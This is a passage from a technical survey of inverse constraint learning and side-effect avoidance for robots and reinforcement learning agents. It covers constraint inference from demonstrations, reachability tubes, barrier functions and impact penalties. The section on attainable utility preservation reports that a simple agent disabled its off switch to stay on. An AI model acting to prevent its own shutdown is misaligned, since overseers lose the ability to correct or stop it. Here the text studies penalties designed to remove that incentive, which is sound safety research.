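| One network trained on all ten tasks | 36 | 0 |

All four maps contain every real wall, so they differ only in their false prohibitions. The single-task map blocks seven of the ten goals.

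Averaging did not help because each network had learned from only one task. If one expert crosses a cell and the other nine never need it, nine networks may mark it as a wall and outweigh the one trained on the crossing. Taking the maximum is worse because it blocks any cell that even one network marks as a wall. Training on all the tasks together gives the crossing its proper weight, since a single safe crossing shows that a cell is open. Another option would be to block only the cells that all ten networks mark as walls, but Kim and colleagues compare only the average and the maximum.

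The policies matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks after one round, but the map of the walls kept improving in later rounds. An imperfect constraint can therefore be good enough for the tasks at hand.

The maze also suited the method because every corridor lies between a start and a goal, so the tasks lead the experts through all of it. If the maze had included a side room with no goal, the learner would have had no more evidence about that room than about the unused oven. The experts were also programs that planned routes on a grid, and people might have been less consistent.

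Other researchers have since used the method in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) to help learn control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system within a safe region.

### How many experts would settle the matter

Kim and colleagues also ask how much data would determine the constraint completely. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. A limit on average cost divides the policies into safe and unsafe ones, and learning the constraint means finding the boundary between them.

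With only two kinds of behaviour to consider, two experts can be enough. Suppose driver A speeds 40% of the time and tailgates 10% of the time, while driver B does each 20% of the time. Both would do more if the rule allowed it, so both are on the boundary. The straight line through these two points is

speeding + 2 × tailgating = 60%.

Tailgating therefore uses up the drivers' allowance twice as fast as speeding does. A third driver who rarely did either would be well inside the boundary, so would not help locate it.

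The paper's identifiability lemma extends this reasoning to every action in every state. Under the lemma, recovering the constraint exactly requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs. A 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves would therefore require 81 × 8 = 648 policies. Each expert must be optimal for their own task, the constraint must limit how well each expert can do, and no expert's policy can be a mixture of the others.

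The lemma also excludes policies at the edge of what is possible, so each expert must take every available action at least occasionally. This can make sense for a limit on average cost, but not for a complete ban, because an expert who never breaks a plate is at the edge by definition. To recover a complete ban, the learner would need to see somebody visit each permitted state and, for each forbidden state, would need a task that made it worth entering. Such tasks do not always exist. In Chou and colleagues' grid with a U-shaped obstacle, no task could show whether the last two cells were forbidden.

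#### Safety on likely tasks

Kim and colleagues reply that exact recovery is "a red herring on realistic problems". A kitchen robot with no reason to climb onto the roof does not need to know whether the roof is off limits. They therefore assume that the demonstrated tasks and the robot's later tasks come from the same distribution.

Their second theorem is that, with enough training tasks, the algorithm finds a constraint that works well on average for new tasks. The average true cost exceeds the experts' by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T, and the average reward is at most 2εT below the experts'. The error ε shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

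The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of constraints the learner considers. Suppose each run has ten steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The learner estimates how much higher the cost of its policies is than that of the experts' under each candidate constraint. To make these estimates accurate to within one point with 95% confidence, the bound in the proof requires about 2,120 tasks for 1,000 candidates and about 3,500 for a million. These are worst-case figures, and ten tasks were enough in the maze.

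Both guarantees are about averages, and a robot that breaks a serious rule on one task in a hundred may hardly change the average cost. The theorem also applies only when new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. If a robot was trained on breakfast and dinner tasks, the theorem doesn't cover how it will behave when clearing out a garage.

### Allowing only mixtures of what experts did

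Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), allows only behaviour that is a mixture of the demonstrations, without trying to determine which absences reflect a rule. Unlike the game, it does not require knowing what reward each expert was pursuing.

The method summarises each policy by its features, such as how much time it spends speeding or tailgating. If f(π) is the list of average feature totals for a policy π, the learner may use π only if

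f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ),

where π₁ to πₖ are the experts' policies and the weights λ are nonnegative and add up to 1. If each cost is a weighted sum of these features, every such mixture is safe. When all the experts are within a limit, any weighted average of their costs is within it too. The experts must be safe for this to hold, but they do not need to be good at their tasks.

Adding a third driver to the earlier example shows how cautious this is. Driver C cares only about keeping a distance, and so never tailgates but speeds 10% of the time. The table shows what we can conclude from the three drivers about some new ways of driving.

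| New behaviour | Speeding | Tailgating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between A and B | 30% | 15% | Safe |
| More speeding than A, same tailgating | 50% | 10% | Forbidden, if all three drivers are optimal |
| More speeding than A, no tailgating | 45% | 0% | Unknown |

The second row follows from an argument in the paper's appendix. The behaviour in that row differs from A's in a direction away from both B's and C's. Whatever made A's driving better for A than theirs would make this behaviour better still, so an optimal driver would have chosen it if it were permitted. The argument doesn't apply to the third row, because A may have liked to tailgate. The true rule permits 45% speeding without tailgating, but CoCoRL rejects that behaviour because no mixture of the three drivers produces it.

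Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can use the same demonstrations to guarantee the safety of any behaviour outside the mixtures. For each such behaviour, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and forbids it. This is a strong argument for using CoCoRL when a violation would be much worse than a poor result, or when nobody knows what the experts wanted.

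The permitted range grows as more experts with different goals provide demonstrations. If the experts are optimal and the new tasks resemble theirs, the range eventually includes the best safe policy. The proof's bound is again pessimistic, requiring about 15,200 demonstrations for 95% confidence that the learner loses no reward when the true safe set has 100 corners.

#### Can mixtures handle a new task?

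The two groups disagree about how well each approach extends to new tasks. A proposition by Lindner and colleagues states that a single penalty may be unable to explain several demonstrators. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not affect the game, because the game weights the shared cost differently in each task. In the earlier shortcut example, a cost of 1 per use explains both drivers if it has a weight of 1 for the first and 5 for the second.

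They also object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay what the experts did, so it could perform very badly on a new task. The experiments by Lindner and colleagues partly support this. On 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often agents could visit ten of the cells, CoCoRL was consistently safe. But when the environment stayed the same, it performed exactly as well as a baseline that picked the most suitable of the experts' policies.

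In a driving simulation, however, CoCoRL handled a task that no expert had demonstrated. It learned from cars turning left and right at a junction, then had to drive straight across. With about 200 demonstrations, it was safe and earned a high reward, while the baseline did much worse because it had no example of going straight. Unlike the baseline, CoCoRL also remained safe when the surrounding drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive.

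The difference comes from the features. Suppose the features are the time spent in each room of a house. If no expert enters the pantry, every mixture spends zero time there, so the pantry is off limits. The robot can enter it freely if the features are only noise, heat and broken plates. The choice of features therefore determines which unvisited places count as unfamiliar, and a poor choice can leave out an important danger.

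Caution can also keep the learner from doing its task. When the permitted range was small, the driving program sometimes failed to find any policy within it. The car then stopped before the junction and stayed there, breaking no rules but earning no reward.

### Two tastes and one destination

Experts can also differ in what they like. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference*, the method by Shah and colleagues, uses these differences to separate shared rules from personal preferences. In their main example, two simulated experts cross a 6-by-6 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One prefers grass, the other prefers rocks, and neither can enter water. The learner receives ten trajectories from each expert, shuffled and unlabeled.

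The method repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type of expert.
2. Update the preferences of each type, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Add forbidden cells with a greedy search like that of Scobee and Sastry, scoring each cell on all the trajectories together.

The learner correctly inferred that one expert liked grass and the other rocks, and it correctly forbade the water. It also forbade several dry cells that neither expert had visited, including an ordinary one near the top right. Both experts were heading for the opposite side of the grid, so they had little reason to visit that cell.

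Modelling two types of expert instead of one made only a small difference to the constraints that Shah and colleagues inferred. The share of cells marked as forbidden that truly were forbidden rose by about one percentage point, and the share of truly forbidden cells that the method found rose by two. Both gains are small compared with the variation between datasets. They are probably small because a visit by either type of expert already shows that a cell is not forbidden.

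More varied tastes would not necessarily remove the false prohibitions. People with different tastes may take different routes between the same two points, but a new task can take them somewhere else. The number of trajectories also matters. With 20 trajectories, the false positive rate rose slightly as the grid grew from 25 cells to 100, because they covered a smaller share of it.

### Choosing which tasks to ask for

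These results suggest improving coverage, the share of permitted states and actions that appear in the demonstrations. Higher coverage leaves fewer permitted states for the learner to forbid by mistake. More recordings of the same task may add little, which is why Scobee and Sastry could miss a ban on moving up and to the left when every agent was heading right.

But high coverage is not enough to find the forbidden states. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) compares random demonstrations around a U-shaped obstacle with ones chosen to be informative. The random ones revealed more of the permitted area but less of the forbidden area, because many of them never came near the obstacle. The paper concludes that any method may need many demonstrations when those demonstrations do not interact with the constraint. A useful set of tasks therefore takes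 people through the permitted areas and gives them a reason to enter the forbidden ones.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a way to choose such tasks. The learner uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to represent a range of plausible boundaries for the forbidden region. It finds a point where the boundary is especially uncertain, then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest route between them should bend around that point. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner updates the model and chooses another task.

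The paper compares this with choosing starts and goals at random. Accuracy is the share of sampled positions that the learner correctly classified as permitted or forbidden.

| Simulated system | Accuracy with chosen tasks | Accuracy with random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
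| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks reduced the share of errors from 5.8% to 0.8%. With the wheeled robot, the improvement came mainly near the obstacles' edges, where random tasks had left the boundary uncertain. The simulated demonstrators were again programs that minimised a known cost function.

In the kitchen example, the learner could ask the expert to bake something. If the expert opens the oven, the learner can drop its false prohibition. If the expert has a working oven and still cooks the dish some other way, the case for a rule against using it becomes much stronger. But the expert must still be available and willing to do the extra task. The drivers in the highway recordings, for example, cannot repeat their trips in heavier traffic.

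## A car driving among trees: constraints that depend on the demonstrator's own abilities

Even with recordings of every possible task, a learner could not tell a forbidden state from one that makes a forbidden state unavoidable. A careful driver never hits a tree, and never drives towards one at 100 km/h from five metres away, because no braking or steering could then prevent the crash. Both events are missing from the recordings, but only the crash breaks the driver's rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failing. Those states depend on the car's brakes and steering, so a constraint learned from one car may not suit another.

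Control engineers call the states in which a failure has happened the failure set. For the driver, these are the states in which the car is touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every state from which the car will end up hitting a tree whatever the driver does, if disturbances such as gusts or slippery ground are as bad as they can be. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) includes only failures within a fixed period, but Qadri and colleagues set no time limit.

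### One tree and two sets of brakes

Suppose a car is heading straight for a tree and cannot steer. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v with maximum braking b. The tube therefore contains every state in which the distance to the tree is less than v²/(2b).

| Speed | Stopping distance, braking at 5 m/s² | Stopping distance, braking at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.05 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m |
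| 20 m/s | 40 m | 20 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 45 m |

Suppose two cars are each driving at 20 m/s towards a tree 30 metres away. The car with weaker brakes is certain to crash, while the other can stop with 10 metres to spare. A safe driver would never enter this state in the first car but might in the second. A learner watching both drivers would therefore infer a different forbidden zone around the tree for each.

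### Why safe driving does not reveal the tree

Imagine one expert who avoids only the failure set and another who avoids the whole tube. They drive the same car and want the same things. A lemma by Qadri and colleagues states that the best policies for these two experts are identical. The proof has two steps:

1. A policy that never enters the failure set never enters the tube either, because from inside the tube it would end up in the failure set.
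2. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that never enters the tube never enters the failure set.

Both experts therefore choose from the same policies, so more recordings of the same car would not show which of the two rules its driver had in mind.

The first step assumes that the expert guards against the worst possible disturbance. A driver who counts on a dry road may pass through states from which stopping on ice would be impossible, so the recordings would include part of the worst-case tube. The recordings must also run long enough to include any crash the car can no longer avoid. A recording that ends with the car at 20 m/s, 10 metres from the tree, would leave the crash out.

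The main theorem concerns a simplified version of the game between a policy and a constraint. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a noisily rational policy, which has some chance of entering every state, including those where the car hits the tree. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits. The best possible classifier gives a state s the score

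ĉ(s) = log(learner's share of visits to s / expert's share of visits to s).

A state that accounts for 4% of the learner's visits and 2% of the expert's gets a score of 0.69. If the expert never visits a state, the score is infinite. Suppose the expert is also noisily rational, and so visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally but never enters the tube. Then the states with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube, and the learner finds it in one round.

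Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that no expert visits every safe state in practice. A learner with ordinary recordings will therefore tend to forbid some harmless places, like the oven that nobody opened, along with the tube.

### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to drive past a round obstacle. Both roll forward at 0.6 unless the controls change their speed. The agile car's controls can add or subtract up to 1.5, and the other car's up to 0.7. The same limits apply to how fast each car can turn. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally.

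The tubes differ because of these numbers. If the agile car is facing the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, faster than any disturbance can push it forward. The other car can reverse at only 0.1, so a disturbance can carry it into the obstacle from some distance away.

The experts were programs that knew where the obstacle was. The learner used the multi-task game to infer a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The researchers also computed the true tubes numerically, on a grid of eight million states. The region learned for the agile car looked much like the obstacle itself, while the region learned for the other car was larger and resembled that car's tube.

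The evidence for this match is mainly visual. Qadri and colleagues also chart accuracy over three training runs, but according to the caption, the comparison is with the obstacle, not the tube. They attribute the errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited.

They also suggest why other researchers had assumed these methods recover the failure set. Experiments in this field often use agile systems, whose tubes hardly extend beyond the obstacle. The volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor are a similar case, since a walker can stop within a step or so.

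### Learning a safety filter for the same machine

The tube can be more useful than the failure set to a learner with the same abilities as the demonstrator, because it already captures when the car must brake. A car given only the tree's location would still have to compute that.

Engineers often express this kind of knowledge as a control barrier function, which gives each state a number B that is positive where the system is safe. The function also limits how quickly B may fall. In a simple version, the system must always have a control available that satisfies

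rate of change of B + αB ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. For the car with weaker brakes, B could be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/10. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may hold its speed 60 metres from the tree but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake as hard as it can. A safety filter applies this condition to a controller that ignores safety, and changes its commands as little as possible.

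Training a neural network to act as a barrier function requires examples of safe and unsafe states, and a state can be unsafe long before any collision. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai obtain these labels from an inferred constraint. They begin with a reference controller that heads for the goal regardless of danger:

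1. Simulate the reference controller, replacing any command that would lead to a state the current constraint forbids.
2. Train the constraint network to distinguish the states in these runs from the states in the expert demonstrations, and repeat.
3. Run the reference controller without a filter, and label a state unsafe if its constraint score reaches a threshold δ.
4. Train the barrier function on these labels.

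The table gives collision rates, then success rates. ROCBF is an earlier method that labels the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The last column gives results for the same kind of barrier function trained on true labels.

| System | ROCBF | Labels from the inferred constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
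| Car with a fixed speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The inferred labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut in step 1, which searches a coarse grid of commands. When Yang and Sibai retrained the barrier function in every round instead, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3% and its success rate rose to 87.6%.

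The results also depend heavily on δ, which they set separately for each system, at values from 0.3 to 0.6. They suggest choosing it by testing on validation data, which requires someone to recognise the failures in those tests. On the task with the robot that can stop instantly, the constraint network marked open ground far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle.

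Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn a barrier function from recorded states, without the expert's actions. They assume that the expert's data are safe and the learner's are unsafe. In their first test, a simulated vehicle drove to a goal in an area without obstacles, and the method still drew a boundary around the expert's path. The boundary may help a robot stay near familiar ground while it practises, but it is not evidence of danger outside.

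### Borrowing a constraint from another car

In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that inferred constraints "can effectively generalize across multiple environments". The braking example shows when this fails. Suppose a car that brakes at 10 m/s² uses the tube of the car that brakes at 5 m/s². At 30 metres from the tree it may go no faster than 17 m/s, although it could stop safely from 24 m/s. It never crashes, but it wastes time, and on a short road the other car's constraint might leave it no way to reach its goal.

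Using the stronger car's tube can be dangerous for the weaker car. That tube permits 20 m/s at 25 metres from the tree. If the weaker car treats the tube as a list of forbidden states and checks only its next move, it may enter that state. It will then hit the tree at about 12 m/s, even if it brakes as hard as it can.

A weaker car that plans its whole route avoids this. It cannot be 25 metres away at 20 m/s without later entering the borrowed tube, so it starts braking at 40 metres, as it would with its own tube. Qadri and colleagues make the same argument for a constraint learned from an extremely agile system, whose tube is the failure set itself.

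They also claim that a clumsy system would be too cautious if it used the tube of a moderately agile one. But they assume that the agile system's tube lies inside the clumsy system's own, and then the claim does not follow. A car that can stay out of its own larger tube can also stay out of the smaller one, so the borrowed constraint rules out nothing that was safe for it. If neither tube contains the other, for example when one car brakes harder and the other turns more tightly, borrowing can make the learner too cautious in some states and, if it checks only its next move, reckless in others. This analysis of transfer is theoretical, and the experiments did not include a car that used another's constraint.

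### Robots that learn from people

A human and a robot differ in many more ways than two cars do. A cook never picks up a hot baking tray with bare hands and may never reach the back of the top shelf. A robot with metal grippers and a long arm could do both. If it assumes the cook could have too, it will mistake the limits of a human body for rules of the kitchen.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. People sometimes carry a full glass with a loose grip because they can tighten their fingers when it starts to slip. The recordings make this look safe, but a robot with slower fingers that holds the glass this loosely may be unable to keep it from falling.

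One remedy is to keep the demonstrator's body out of what the robot learns. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) describes a system that learns from human demonstrations where to make contact with objects. A separate optimiser works out how a particular robot can make that contact. After the optimiser's model of the robot was changed, the same learned policy ran on a second arm, with a success rate of 75% on tasks without extra constraints and 68% on tasks with them. On one task it succeeded in only 4 of 10 attempts, because the arm's thicker links had trouble fitting through a slim handle. The constraints in these tests came from written task descriptions, so the system did not have to infer them from what people never did.

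*FeasibleCap* (2026) instead changes the demonstrations, guiding people as they record towards movements that a chosen robot arm can perform. The arm successfully replayed 8 of 10 demonstrations when the guidance was based on its own abilities, and 7 of 10 when it was based on those of another seven-joint arm with similar reach. *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) reports that ordinary imitation works well on lightweight arms but deteriorates on robots with very different physical properties.

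Such guidance would create a new kind of gap in a constraint learner's data, because the recordings would lack any movement the guidance had steered people away from, even if no rule forbids it.

### Finding the tree itself

A learner can sometimes recover more than the tube if it knows what kind of rule to look for. If it knows that the rule depends only on the car's position, it can infer that any position a driver has occupied, at any speed, is permitted. At 1 m/s, even the car with weaker brakes can safely come within 10 centimetres of the tree, so the learner could locate the tree almost exactly from recordings of slow manoeuvres.

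*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested this kind of transfer. Its classifier learned from a simulated four-legged "ant" that positions below −3 on one axis were forbidden. The researchers then gave the constraint to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot whose task was to move in a circle. For the point robot, they retrained the classifier on position alone, because the other measurements described the ant's body. Both new robots reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but robots that used them earned less reward than robots that ignored the rule, which suggests those methods had forbidden too much. The rule was a fixed boundary in space, so it suited transfer better than a rule about speed or grip would have.

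Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, the forbidden states would be the tube of the car with better brakes, and adding cars with worse brakes would not shrink it. For each state outside the failure set, the method needs at least one demonstrator that can enter it safely. A car that steers well could therefore add information even if its brakes are poor.

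#### Working back from a swerve

If the learner knows the demonstrator's abilities, it can try to separate their effects from those of the constraints. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) study robots that carry furniture together, where one may know about an obstacle that another does not. The observing robot knows how its partner moves, how the partner's safety filter works, and which action the partner would have taken without the obstacle. It infers the obstacle's position from the difference between that action and the one the partner actually took.

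Suppose the partner is at position 0 on a line and intends to move to 1.5, but its filter stops it at 0.764. The filter keeps h = (s − θ)² − 1 from falling by more than half in one step, where s is the robot's position and θ is the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1. If the filter held the robot back exactly at this limit, then

(0.764 − θ)² − 1 = ½(θ² − 1).

The solutions are about 0.06 and 3. The filter held the robot back, so the obstacle must be ahead of the robot, which means θ is 3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that one such observation is enough to locate a round obstacle of known size if the filter had to intervene and the robot can move freely in every relevant direction. They also tested the approach on four-legged robots. A person has no such filter, and an observer seldom knows exactly what a person would otherwise have done.

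#### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

A learner that is wrong about the demonstrator's abilities will infer the wrong constraint. Suppose a driver in a hurry brakes from 20 m/s at the last possible moment, 40 metres before a tree. If the learner assumes the car can brake at 5.5 m/s², when the true figure is 5, it will place the tree 36.4 metres ahead, which is 3.6 metres too close. If it assumes 10 m/s², it will place the tree 20 metres too close.

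For the version of their method in which the form of the constraint is known, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a small error in the learned motion model shifts the inferred constraint at most roughly in proportion to the error. For the driver, the shift is about 8 metres for each 1 m/s² of error. At that rate, the first mistake would shift the constraint by 4 metres, which is close to the true shift, but the second would shift it by 40 metres, which is twice the true one. The result is therefore useful for a slightly inaccurate model of the same machine, but of little use for a model of a different kind of body.

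### The set of constraints that fit

Several constraints can explain the same driver's behaviour even when the learner knows the car perfectly. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) therefore try to recover the whole set of cost functions that fit the expert's behaviour without forbidding anything needlessly. For a hard constraint, these functions give a positive cost to every action that would have earned more reward but that the expert never takes, and zero cost to all other actions. Each positive cost is ζA, where A is the extra reward the action would have earned and ζ is any positive number. If carrying on at full speed would have earned 2 points more than braking, costs of 1 and 100 fit equally well.

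In some states every action leads to a violation, so there is no expert behaviour to explain, and the theory leaves these states out. For the car, these are the states inside the tube. The theory therefore describes the tube's edge, by identifying the actions that a safe driver avoids at the last moment when a violation can still be prevented.

To calculate A, the learner must know where each action leads and what the expert would do. It estimates both from samples, and each halving of the bound on its error takes about four times as many. Yue and colleagues propose two ways to choose the samples. BEAR explores wherever the remaining error could matter most. PCSE also ignores policies that are unlikely to be optimal because they earn too little reward or break the estimated constraint by too much.

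They compared these with four common exploration strategies, including random exploration, on four small grids where 5% of moves did not go as intended. PCSE needed the fewest samples and reached a similar final performance. On two of the grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. Exploration cannot identify those cells, just as it cannot determine ζ.

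The method also requires an expert who can say what they would do in each state the learner visits, and the learner must explore with the expert's abilities. Yue and colleagues leave the question of transfer to future work. If a learner explored in a car that brakes at 10 m/s² while consulting a driver whose car brakes at 5 m/s², it would discover that braking 20 metres from the tree is quicker than braking 40 metres from it. Since the driver never brakes that late, the learner would conclude that a rule forbids it, and further exploration would strengthen that conclusion.

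## An unbroken vase: inferring which side effects to avoid

The methods so far learn from recordings of somebody at work. A household robot may have no recordings when it arrives in a new home, but it can look at the home. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves, so the current state of a room is evidence of what they want. If a vase is still intact after people have walked past it for months, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

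### Why instructions leave side effects out

Someone who asks for a chore wants the house changed, but most possible changes to a house are bad, as Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*. People rarely mention the changes they want to avoid, because the house is already as they want it in those respects. For example, someone who sends a robot to fetch a parcel isn't thinking about the vase on the way. A robot trained only on a reward for fetching parcels will break the vase if that saves a step.

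*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons why designers also miss side effects. Many are hard to foresee, people disagree about which ones matter, and a machine may operate in a setting unlike the one where its makers tested it. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. The problem emerged only once the product reached homes in Asia.

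Designers can correct the reward after each mistake, but this doesn't prevent the first one, such as a broken vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes such corrections as tedious, with no guarantee that the machine will behave well in the next new situation.

### Ten trips past the vase

Suppose someone has made ten trips through a room with two equally long routes, one of which crosses the spot where a vase stands. A person who didn't care about the vase would be equally likely to take either route on each trip, so the vase would survive all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. A careful person would always leave it intact. An unbroken vase therefore favours care over indifference by 1,024 to 1, the same likelihood ratio as recordings of all ten trips avoiding it. If neither route crossed that spot, the vase would survive either way and the ratio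 would be 1.

A single look at the room can replace ten recordings because a broken vase stays broken. A door can be opened and closed again, so a closed door is evidence only about the last trip. If an indifferent person leaves it open after half of all trips, the likelihood ratio is 2 whether there were ten trips or a thousand. The state of a room is therefore most informative about lasting damage, though someone may have repaired or replaced what was damaged. If the owner buys a new vase whenever one breaks, an intact vase suggests that she wants one there, but not that she never knocks it over.

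### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot has an accurate model of how the world works and a list of features, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice, the person who lived in the room, is standing on a carpet. A candidate reward gives each feature a weight, and a state's reward is the weighted sum of its features. The method assumes that Alice is noisily rational and acted for T steps before the robot arrived.

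For each set of weights θ, the robot calculates how probable the present state s₀ would be. It doesn't know what Alice did, so it adds up every past that could have ended there:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀.

In the example, ten trips with a choice of two routes each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pasts. An indifferent person is equally likely to have followed any of them, and only one leaves the vase intact, so the sum is 1/1,024. Someone who dislikes crossing the vase's spot is more likely to have followed that one past. The table shows the effect of a penalty for each crossing.

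| Penalty | Chance of crossing on one trip | Chance that the vase survives ten trips | Compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.4% | 45 times higher |
| 3 | 4.7% | 62% | 630 times higher |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% | 957 times higher |

The probability never stops rising with the penalty, so choosing the weights that maximize it would make the penalty infinite. RLSP therefore starts with a prior that favors weights close to zero, a normal distribution centered on zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of the penalty in this example is about 1.6 after ten trips and 3.4 after a hundred. The estimate is zero if no trip went near the vase.

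The algorithm finds the weights by gradient ascent, which means improving them in small steps. In words, each step works as follows:

1. Take all the pasts that could have led to the present state, and weight each by its probability under the current θ.
2. Count how often each feature occurs in these pasts.
3. Count how often it would occur if Alice started from the same place and acted on the current θ.
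4. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the possible pasts, and lower the weights of features that are more common in the predicted behaviour.

With no penalty, the robot predicts that Alice would cross the vase's spot on five of the ten trips. In every past consistent with the unbroken vase, she never crosses it, so the step increases the penalty. At a penalty of 3, the robot predicts about 0.5 crossings, so the increase is ten times smaller. In worlds with chance events, the full calculation also corrects for outcomes that Alice could not have foreseen.

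Even a modest grid has too many possible pasts to list. RLSP avoids listing them by using dynamic programming, which works forward one step at a time and combines all the pasts that lead to the same state. This method still requires a world small enough for the robot to go through every state.

### Penalties that need no evidence about people

A robot could also avoid side effects without working out what anyone wants, by penalising every large change. The crudest version penalises any deviation from the features of the room as the robot found it.

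Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise lost possibilities instead. Their measure compares the present state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0),

where R(x; s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. In the simplest case, R is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. Suppose a room contains one vase, and the robot could reach every possible state before touching it. The vase is intact in half of those states, so breaking it costs 0.5. With two vases, breaking one costs 0.5 and breaking both costs 0.75. If the measure checked only whether the robot could restore the baseline, it would charge the full penalty of 1 for the first vase, and the robot would have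 no reason to spare the second.

A weight β sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the balance with two irreversible acts. The penalty should outweigh the small amount of time saved by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

The choice of baseline can create strange incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot gains by preventing changes that other people cause. In one test, it could take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. A baseline in which the robot never acted avoids this, but can lead the robot to undo its own work. When the task is to save a vase from falling off the belt, the robot collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action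 with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives, provided the comparison also includes delayed effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it never pursues. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

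Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could still collect for extra goal i after acting. The method divides this by the agent's total ability to achieve the extra goals, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward.

The extra goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that protects its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will tend to protect what people care about too. In experiments on small grids, five random goals were enough. The weight λ still mattered, because too small a value allowed side effects and the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1.

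The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on improves its prospects for nearly every goal. The simplest version disabled the switch anyway, because it looked only one step ahead. With future rewards discounted by 0.996 per step, a goal of staying on adds a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch early. The penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with an actual shutdown.

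*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extends this method to larger simulated worlds by replacing its many random goals with a single learned one. Relative reachability is harder to scale, because a naive version must estimate how to get from every state to every other, which means a million pairs for a thousand states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also extends the original method. It allows other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ during use to give a formal guarantee on the rate of violations.

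### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives on small grids. One followed the instruction alone, one penalised any deviation from the features the robot first saw, and one used relative reachability with a baseline of doing nothing. In these tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting point.

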